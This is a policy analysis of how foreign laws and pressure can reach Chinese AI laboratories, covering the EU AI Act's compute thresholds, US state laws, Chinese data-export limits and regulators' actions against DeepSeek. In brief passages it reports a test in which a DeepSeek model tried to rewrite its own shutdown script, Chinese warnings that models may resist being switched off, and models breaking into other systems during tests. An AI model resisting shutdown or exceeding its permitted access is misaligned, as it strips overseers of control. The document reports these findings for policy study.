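# Regulating Chinese AI Laboratories from Abroad: Legal Limits and Channels of Influence

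## Chinese AI laboratories and the safety practices at issue

More than a dozen Chinese organisations build large general-purpose AI models, and the best of these models are some months behind the strongest American ones. Many officials, researchers and companies in the United States and Europe want the Chinese developers to adopt the safety practices that leading Western laboratories have built up since about 2023, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and publishing the results. No foreign government can order this directly, because the laboratories operate under Chinese law. A foreign state can compel them only through its control over its own market, intermediaries on its soil, and goods the laboratories want to buy. Outsiders can also try to influence them through persuasion, example, competition and commercial interest. How much any of these can achieve depends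 on who the laboratories are, how they distribute their models, and what outsiders are asking them to do.

### The developers, their owners and their income

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) divides Chinese AI developers into start-ups, large technology companies and non-profit or university laboratories. Four of the best-known developers are large companies with older businesses: Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing), whose Qwen team builds the models of the same name; Tencent (games and the WeChat app); ByteDance (TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin); and Baidu (search). Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly traded, while ByteDance is private. The start-ups are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi models), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu; GLM models), MiniMax and StepFun. Z.ai and MiniMax went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Venture capital, some of it from Alibaba,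 funded Moonshot's growth.

DeepSeek has the most unusual ownership of the group. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90% of the company until June 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion in its first round to include outside investors, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Liang himself put in about $3 billion of that. Most other investors had to buy into a partnership that he manages, where they have no votes and their stakes are locked up for five years. China's state-backed AI fund was the exception. It invested directly and has voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), though it contributed only about $150 million, or 2% of the round. More state money followed in October, when the investors included some of the country's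 most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and see no conventional business model in it. They think investors are funding it as a national champion and expect the state to support it. Central and local governments both want shares in start-ups, but firms that plan to expand abroad often resist because a state shareholder can put them at a disadvantage in foreign markets.

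Nearly all of them have weak income. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks the Chinese industry may stay unprofitable until 2030. In Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, he identifies ByteDance's Doubao as the Chinese AI app that makes money, while DeepSeek and Tencent give their chatbots away. Prices for paid services are very low. Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers* cites a test workload that cost $0.03 on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 on Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Graylin reports that Chinese customers pay for video generation but rarely for text, so revenue growth now comes from abroad, which makes foreign buyers important to the laboratories in a way that foreign laws are not.

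### How close their best models are

The most recent comparison shows Chinese models furthest behind. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, combines many tests into one index. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Tom's Hardware puts the lag at up to nine months. In September, Mozilla estimated a lag of three to six months for open-weight models, which anyone may download.

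Some of that movement is real, and some reflects a change in measurement. Artificial Analysis had just changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do a little worse, so the November scores are not comparable with the summer's. But the slide had begun earlier. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

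Epoch AI, a research institute that scores models on a general capabilities index, has a longer record. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. From January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months. This comparison was not by country, but the strongest open models in the data, such as Kimi K2.6, were Chinese.

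The gap looks wider in hacking, an ability that is important for safety. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. (Tom's Hardware seems to have mistaken this for a gap in general intelligence.) Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on cyberattack tasks in a British and American study of July 2026, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

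Other measures point to a near tie. Stanford University's AI Index, which Business Today (2026) summarised in April, called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March. Lea found a 3% gap in October on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. These figures can be consistent with Epoch's, because a 3% difference in score does not show how many months it takes to make up, and a test on which every leading model scores above 80 leaves little room to tell them apart. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the era in which it was designed. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that evaluations have shown a steady Chinese lag for a year, while Washington has kept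 talking as if China were about to overtake.

The lag in months is the more useful figure for safety. Most of the evidence fits a lag of four to nine months, and the lag in late 2026 is probably toward the upper end of that range. If Barry's estimate is right, a level of hacking ability that only closed models had in spring is available to anyone with enough hardware by the following winter.

### Hosted service and open weights

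A model can reach its users in two ways. The first is a hosted service, in which the developer runs the model on servers it controls and people use it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Because every request passes through the developer's software, the developer can screen questions and answers, log both against an account, and close the account of anyone plainly trying to build malware. When a fault turns up, the developer can correct or withdraw the model for all users at once.

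Releasing open weights means publishing a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model. The screening programs, logs and account system are separate software and remain on the developer's machines. The published parameters retain whatever the developer trained into them, including a tendency to refuse certain requests, but users can weaken that tendency with further training. The developer also cannot recall the files once thousands of people have copied them.

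Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, recently tested a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's filters. In 40% of runs without the filters and 12% with them, the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The exact percentages deserve some caution because the account is second-hand and puts DeepSeek's headquarters in the wrong city. Even so, good behaviour by the chatbot on a company's website is poor evidence about the downloadable version. DeepSeek's release policy of 3 December 2026 reflects this by requiring a separate approval for each channel, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains.

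Chinese developers rely much more on open-weight releases than American developers do. Meinhardt and colleagues give several motives: reputation among researchers abroad, improvements from a community of outside programmers, and pressure from rivals who already publish their models. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but the company gave in and released Ernie 4.5 openly in June 2025. By September of that year, 63% of new modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were based on Chinese models.

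Chinese laboratories do not release all their models openly, and the practice may be becoming less common. Alibaba offers its newest large model, Qwen 4, only through an API. Other companies also run open models on their own servers and sell access to them. Fireworks, an American host, was handling more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. An American host can add its own filters, and it is subject to American law even when the developer is not.

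### What "Western safety norms" means

The phrase covers six practices, all of which turn up in some form at the leading American laboratories.

- A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or could act outside human control. It counts for most when the developer runs it before release.
- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, at what level (the threshold) it must act, and what it will then do.
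- A system card comes out together with a model and reports its safety tests and safeguards.
- In a staged release the developer starts with a few testers or vetted customers and widens access as evidence comes in. This suits a hosted service. With open weights, all the stages have to come before publication.
- Outside evaluators, who do not work for the developer, test the model themselves, ideally before the public gets it.
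- Incident disclosure means telling the authorities or the public when a model has caused harm or slipped its controls.

These practices are all recent and still unsettled in the West. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages in 2019, but Anthropic published the first safety framework with thresholds only in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can change them. Laws came later and cover only some of the practices. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and in September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which covers safety frameworks and incident reports from the largest developers. Triolo describes the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute as only "beginning" to play their role in Western governance. A Chinese laboratory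 that skips one of the six practices may be breaking with a custom that some American competitors follow only loosely.

Calling these practices "Western" also understates the contribution of Chinese scientists. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue, all of Tsinghua University in Beijing, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The article, published in *Science* in May 2024, called on companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures if their models reached specific red-line capabilities, which is the core idea of a safety framework. China also has its own evaluators. Triolo describes a loose network in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds much of the testing infrastructure, while institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for and why.

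Graylin's contacts in Shanghai said the leading Chinese laboratories do safety work because regulators require it, and the regulators care most about information security and political content. The laboratories gave little priority to loss of control, in which operators can no longer reliably correct or stop a system. This account rests on one visitor's conversations in a single July, but it gives a rough baseline for judging later changes.

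### Telling influence from parallel development

A Chinese laboratory that adopts one of the six practices may be responding to foreign pressure or example. It may equally have developed the practice independently, because engineers who build similar systems run into similar problems. Four checks help to distinguish these explanations, though they rarely settle a case.

Timing is the easiest criterion to apply. A change that came before a foreign law, test or meeting cannot be a response to it. Coming afterwards is much weaker evidence that the change was a response, because 2026 had so many incidents, summits and new rules that almost any change would closely follow one of them.

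Shared wording is better evidence of influence, particularly when a laboratory adopts an unusual term, a threshold or a whole list of risk categories. It shows that somebody read the earlier document, though not why they acted on it. Foreign influence can also reach a laboratory through other Chinese organisations. DeepSeek's policy borrows red-line categories from a framework co-written by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so tracing foreign influence on DeepSeek requires finding out where those two organisations got the categories. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek attributes its red lines mainly to expert judgement in frontier safety and to an emerging international discussion, which leaves the extent of foreign influence unclear.

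A laboratory gives up more when it changes its conduct than when it publishes a policy, which a few people can write in a few weeks. Delaying a release, withholding weights that competitors give away, or using scarce chips for tests can set a laboratory back, so one that does so presumably has a reason. Testing is also a greater burden for smaller laboratories. By Qian's figures, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so a test programme of equal scale would occupy a far larger share of its people.

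Most apparent successes of foreign influence have other possible explanations. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed was a business decision, although it resembles the caution that Western critics recommend. An order from Beijing could also explain such a decision. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, which would keep weights in China for reasons unrelated to foreign safety norms. A laboratory's own test results, such as a model resisting shutdown, can also alert it to a problem without any foreign involvement.

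Beijing's role is hard to assess. In September 2026 TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, published a new version of its AI safety framework, in which it warned for the first time that the most capable models might get around their safeguards and resist being switched off. Actualno attributes DeepSeek's policy directly to this shift in Chinese thinking. That may well be right, and it would count against direct foreign influence on the company. But Chinese regulators also read foreign research. If TC260 took the warning from abroad, foreign influence reached DeepSeek through the order from Beijing, and the four checks have to be repeated for the regulator.

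## Why foreign law binds a Chinese laboratory only in part

A state can make a law that covers what a company does in another country, but it normally cannot enforce that law there. International lawyers call the power to make a law apply to someone "rule-making jurisdiction" and the power to carry it out by inspection, seizure, arrest or penalty "enforcement jurisdiction". The EU's AI Act, for example, formally applies to firms outside the EU, including DeepSeek, but the EU would have difficulty enforcing it against a company whose people, computers and money are in China.

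### The Lotus judgment

The classic statement of the difference comes from the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish vessel, the *Boz-Kourt*, killing eight Turkish sailors and passengers. When the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and prosecuted him for manslaughter. France objected that only French courts could try him. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice (the forerunner of the International Court of Justice), which ruled for Turkey in 1927.

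The Court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a custom or treaty allows it. But inside its own territory, a state has wide discretion to apply its laws to events elsewhere. Turkey had stayed within both rules, because it sent nobody to France and acted only once Demons was in a Turkish port. France believed the prosecutors were relying on an article of the Turkish penal code that covered foreigners' offences abroad, and even that article applied only if the offender "is arrested in Turkey".

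*Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records that the judges split six to six and the President's casting vote decided the judgment, although Moore himself objected only to the use of that one article. Most international lawyers today would give states less freedom to make rules than the Court did. They expect a state to show a recognised link to the conduct, such as its own territory, its own nationals or effects at home. The restriction on enforcement has held up better, and nobody seriously claims that European inspectors could lawfully enter an office in Hangzhou without China's consent.

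AI laws usually satisfy the stricter modern view, which requires a real link between a state and what it regulates. Offering a model to customers in Europe is a clear link to Europe, so a Chinese laboratory that did this would have a weak case that the EU had no right to regulate the model. Its practical position is much stronger, because it can keep its staff and assets in China, where the EU cannot enforce its rules.

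### What a regulator has to get hold of

Property and staff within its jurisdiction give a foreign regulator the most leverage over a Chinese company, as the European Commission, the EU's executive, has shown with shopping platforms. *EU verwarnt Temu erneut wegen des Vertriebs illegaler Produkte* (Hancock) reports that the Commission fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 and Alibaba's AliExpress €550 million in July under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Inspectors had also visited Temu in Ireland unannounced in December 2025, in a separate case about foreign subsidies. Even so, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for documents about its EU activities, IT systems and business records.

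A local representative is a weaker substitute. Some laws require a foreign company to appoint a person or firm that keeps its documents and answers the regulator's letters. This gives the regulator a local contact, but the representative does not own the company's chips or bank accounts. A company that has nothing else in Europe also loses little by failing to appoint one.

Regulators can instead go through an intermediary, such as an app store, a search engine, a cloud company or a website that hosts models. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images took effect. The same day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission did not have to find the apps' makers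 first. Regulators have also used intermediaries to act against DeepSeek's app. This works less well for open weights, because an order to Hugging Face would not affect copies held elsewhere.

Otherwise, enforcement depends on help from the Chinese state. Chinese courts can recognise foreign civil judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. But courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's regulatory fines, and the EU has no agreement with China for collecting fines under the AI Act. China does not extradite its own citizens, so a criminal case against a Chinese engineer would have to wait until the engineer travelled abroad.

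Foreign regulators can reach some Chinese developers more easily than others. Alibaba and ByteDance train their models in China, but they have large businesses in Europe, with staff and revenue that a regulator can reach. DeepSeek and Moonshot are much harder to reach, because their researchers, records and main offices are in China and they have no comparable European business to lose. A regulator has to rely mostly on intermediaries to influence them.

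In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe three ways a company can respond to a costly local rule: it can comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity elsewhere while still supplying customers. Evasion is hard for a carmaker, because customs officers can seize its cars at a port, and easy for a company that sends software over the internet. Their example is Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and so avoided European copyright liability for the scanning while Europeans could still use the service. Training a model in Hangzhou and offering it in Paris follows the same pattern. Lancieri and colleagues add that evasion is fairly rare even among digital firms, partly because companies know that governments can extend their laws abroad in response. That deterrent depends on whether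 the government can enforce the extended law, so it should work better on Alibaba than on DeepSeek.

### How the EU AI Act applies to a foreign developer

Article 2 of the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Even a free download can count. A separate clause covers AI systems run outside the EU when people use their output inside it. The drafters wanted to stop companies from avoiding the Act by running their AI abroad and importing the results. A law firm briefing republished on Mondaq gives the example of a European company's Chinese subsidiary that uses a Chinese chatbot to write reports for its parent. According to the briefing, nobody yet knows how broadly regulators will interpret "used in the Union".

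A developer can avoid the first clause by keeping a model out of Europe. Tencent did this on paper in November 2024, when it released its Hunyuan-Large model under a licence that excluded the EU. If a European company nevertheless builds such a model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, with all of a provider's duties. The EU can enforce those duties against the company more easily, but the company did not train the model and may not know what went into it.

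The duties depend on how powerful the model is and how its developer releases it. As Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* sets out, every provider must in principle:

- keep technical documentation on training and testing, and give it to regulators on request;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
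- publish a summary of the training data.

Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the documentation, keep a copy for ten years and cooperate with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why.

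Open-weight developers are exempt from many of these duties. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, needs neither the technical documentation nor a representative, though it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. For many Chinese releases, this exemption removes the duties that would have been most useful for safety.

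The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models. The provider then needs a representative and full documentation. It must also test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model from theft and tampering. Several of these duties closely match what Western governments want from Chinese laboratories. Whether EU law requires them of DeepSeek therefore depends heavily on whether its models have systemic risk.

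### Working out the compute threshold

The Act presumes that a model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof.

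Outsiders can estimate the number from two figures that many Chinese developers publish:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. The estimate uses active parameters because most large Chinese models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12), or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a third of the EU's threshold.

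The calculation gives higher results for two 2026 models. Z.ai reported 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens for GLM-5, and DeepSeek reported 49 billion and more than 32 trillion for V4-Pro.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of EU line (10^25) | Share of California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3% |
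| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 94% | 9% |

V4-Pro is too close to the threshold for this method to show whether it crosses. At its size, training on 34 trillion tokens would be enough. The Act counts the cumulative compute used for training, including fine-tuning, but the formula omits some of it, such as the extra computation for long texts and the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Only 6% more compute would bring V4-Pro to the threshold, so it may well be over it already.

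Figures like these can be partly checked. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips for V3's main training run. At the chip's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, that time would allow about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, so the estimate above implies that the chips ran at about 35% of that speed, a normal rate. But both figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other, and an inspector would still want the logs. The Act as a whole has the same weakness. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

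The Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the compute threshold by designating it as having systemic risk, based on its abilities, size, training data or number of users. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Pinsent Masons in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown how to reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that the threshold should change over time and work alongside tests of capability. Pinsent Masons thought the Commission was very likely to consider DeepSeek for designation whether or not it met the threshold. Designation is a better tool than the threshold for Chinese models because chip shortages push their developers to get more ability out of each operation, which makes compute a poor measure of what the models can do.

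### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand information and documents, access models to evaluate them, require corrective measures, and impose fines. Under Article 101, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls these some of the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI, and notes that independent evaluations can include access to source code. In serious cases, the Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

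The maximum fine varies widely among Chinese developers and is largest for the kind of company that is easiest to reach. The 3% figure exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, so a start-up with less revenue faces at most €15 million. For DeepSeek, that would be roughly 0.2% of the money it raised in June 2026. Alibaba had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group, Alibaba's maximum fine would be about $4 billion, and the Commission could collect from its European business.

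Access to a model is less of a problem when its weights are public, because the AI Office can download GLM-5 or V4-Pro and test it without anyone's permission. The office still needs the laboratory to provide training records, internal test results, incident reports and anything unreleased. It also needs enough staff, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people to cover all providers when the enforcement powers took effect.

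Some of the best-known Chinese models do not yet have to comply with the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) explains that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period covers DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which caused alarm in Europe in early 2025, but not models released in 2026.

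No Chinese developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. The list did not include Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent or Z.ai. Meta was not on it either, so refusing to sign is not unique to Chinese companies, and companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way. But signing brings contact with the regulator. The European Commission says in its guidance that most of the relevant providers have signed, and that the AI Office has been holding technical talks with providers about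 risk since 2025.

Some Chinese firms have nevertheless received formal letters. In late August 2026 the AI Office used its investigatory powers for the first time, sending two sets of information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The requests are legally binding, and if the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself.

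Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in October that several Chinese companies were among the recipients but did not name them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, she put the safety requests at about ten and the copyright requests at about twenty. Mondaq gives more than thirty copyright requests, but that seems to be the total for both kinds. It matters which kind the Chinese companies received, because a question about outside safety tests would be the most direct legal pressure a foreign government has yet put on a Chinese laboratory's safety work, whereas one about copyrighted books would be ordinary commercial regulation.

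Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying a Bloomberg report from early December, says the Commission could open formal proceedings against two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that month or in January. Both had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Those disclosures are reason enough to start with them, so the choice does not show that the Commission regards Chinese firms as beyond its reach. The case does show how much European supervision depends on what companies admit, since the AI Office would have little to ask a Beijing laboratory that kept a similar incident quiet.

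### California and New York

Two American states have laws on frontier models, and neither exempts foreign companies. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall only on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

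New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to align its thresholds with California's. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so a foreign laboratory with users in the state could fall within it. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

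By their published figures, the Chinese laboratories use too little compute to fall under either state's law. V4-Pro used about 9% of the compute threshold, and a model of its size would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach it. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu easily pass the revenue test, but the stricter duties apply only to companies that pass both the revenue and compute tests. A Chinese laboratory could therefore release a model that matched last year's best American systems and have no obligations under California's law, while the American company that built such a system had to publish a framework. The Commission can bring a model below its compute threshold under its rules because of the model's capabilities, but neither state has a similar power.

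If a Chinese developer violated California law, the state's attorney general would face the same difficulty as the Commission, with fewer tools. The state could sue an American subsidiary or pursue assets in California, but it could not collect a penalty in Hangzhou.

### Chinese limits on answering foreign regulators

A Chinese laboratory willing to cooperate with foreign authorities might still need permission from its own government. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authority. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, applies the same rule to personal information. A company that violates Article 36 faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan (about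 $140,000), or up to 5 million yuan and possible closure if the consequences are serious.

Neither law defines a foreign "law enforcement body", and the Chinese term can include agencies that enforce administrative rules. An AI Office demand for training logs or internal test results could plausibly fall under Article 36, even when the material contains no state secrets. Handing over a system card that the laboratory has already published should cause no difficulty. The rule most affects the unpublished evidence that a regulator needs to check a company's public claims.

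European judges do not automatically accept a conflict with Chinese law as an excuse for refusing EU regulators' demands. In 2024 the Commission inspected the Dutch and Polish subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails held on servers in China. The companies argued that handing them over could break Chinese law, but in August the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand. However, the Commission could inspect Nuctech's EU subsidiaries and, if necessary, fine them. A Chinese company with no subsidiaries in the EU can more easily follow Chinese law and ignore the Commission.

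China also has laws to resist foreign measures. In January 2021 the Ministry of Commerce issued rules that allow it to forbid Chinese companies to comply with certain foreign laws, and allow a company to sue another whose compliance causes it loss. These rules mainly target American sanctions that stop Chinese firms from trading with third countries such as Iran. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 forbids anyone to carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added regulations on countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by foreign states. These regulations have a higher legal rank than the ministry's rules and are not limited to sanctions.

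The two older instruments fit the AI Act poorly because it applies to American, European and Chinese providers alike and does not stop anyone from trading with a third country. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law would fit a measure that singled out DeepSeek much better. The 2026 regulations give Beijing more discretion because the Chinese government decides what counts as "improper", and it can more easily portray a demand for records held in China that way than a rule about what a company may sell in Europe.

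Article 36 allows a transfer if Beijing approves it, and Beijing has given approval under enough pressure. For years China prevented American inspectors from examining the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York. A 2020 American law then put those companies at risk of removal from American exchanges. In August 2022 the two governments' regulators signed an agreement, and by December the American inspectors, working in Hong Kong, reported full access to the audit firms they had selected. The United States had leverage because many large Chinese companies wanted to keep their American listings. An AI regulator that wanted a laboratory's internal test records would probably need similar leverage, as well as the Chinese government's agreement.

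## What happened when regulators acted against DeepSeek

Foreign regulators have acted against DeepSeek more often than against any other Chinese laboratory. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within days its free chatbot app topped the American App Store. The service stored users' prompts and uploads on servers in China. Privacy authorities in 13 European jurisdictions and South Korea soon opened inquiries, and governments including those in Canberra and Washington banned DeepSeek from official devices.

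*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study from a French research chair on AI law, gives the fullest account. It is useful partly because several regulators made different demands of the same small company within a few months. They could do this because DeepSeek had no office in the EU. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company with a European head office deals mainly with one national authority, but every national authority could act alone on DeepSeek.

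### Italy's block and a later settlement

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek's companies in Hangzhou and Beijing which personal data they collected, why, and on what legal grounds. It also asked whether they stored the data in China and whether they trained their AI on data scraped from the web. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

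The GDPR covers a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people inside. Having a website that Europeans can open is not enough, so DeepSeek's claim that the GDPR did not apply to it had some basis. But the Garante found that the website still served Italians and that registered users could still use the service. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected to, among other things, a privacy policy available only in English, unclear legal grounds for processing, and data storage in China that it said breached the GDPR's security rules.

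Christakis and Raj found that every European authority that considered DeepSeek's argument about jurisdiction rejected it. The Garante has since applied the same test to an American firm. According to Mondaq's *When AI Meets Children*, in July 2026 it fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, which has no EU office, partly because the service was available in Italian.

The Italian block on DeepSeek was still in force in January 2026. OpenAI had got a similar block lifted within weeks in 2023 by rewriting its privacy notices and letting users keep their data out of training. DeepSeek also rewrote its privacy policy, adding a section for European users on 14 February 2025, but this did not end the Garante's case.

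A second Italian regulator, the competition authority, had more success. It also enforces consumer law, and it objected that DeepSeek barely warned users that its answers could be false, and that its one generic notice was not in Italian. It closed the case on 16 December 2025 after DeepSeek offered binding commitments. According to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*, DeepSeek committed to display permanent warnings in Italian and to work to reduce false answers through better filtering of training data, further training and access to reputable sources. It had 90 days to carry out these commitments.

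DeepSeek had denied any plan to enter Italy, but by the end of the year it had promised to show Italian users banners in Italian, while the Garante's order still barred it from processing their data. Christakis and Raj leave this settlement out of their study, although it is one of the clearest cases of DeepSeek cooperating with a European regulator.

### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) also had no local DeepSeek office to contact, and emailed its first questions on 31 January. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean privacy law into account when it launched worldwide. On 15 February it followed the PIPC's recommendation and withdrew the app from Korean app stores, though existing users kept their access. It appointed a local representative that month.

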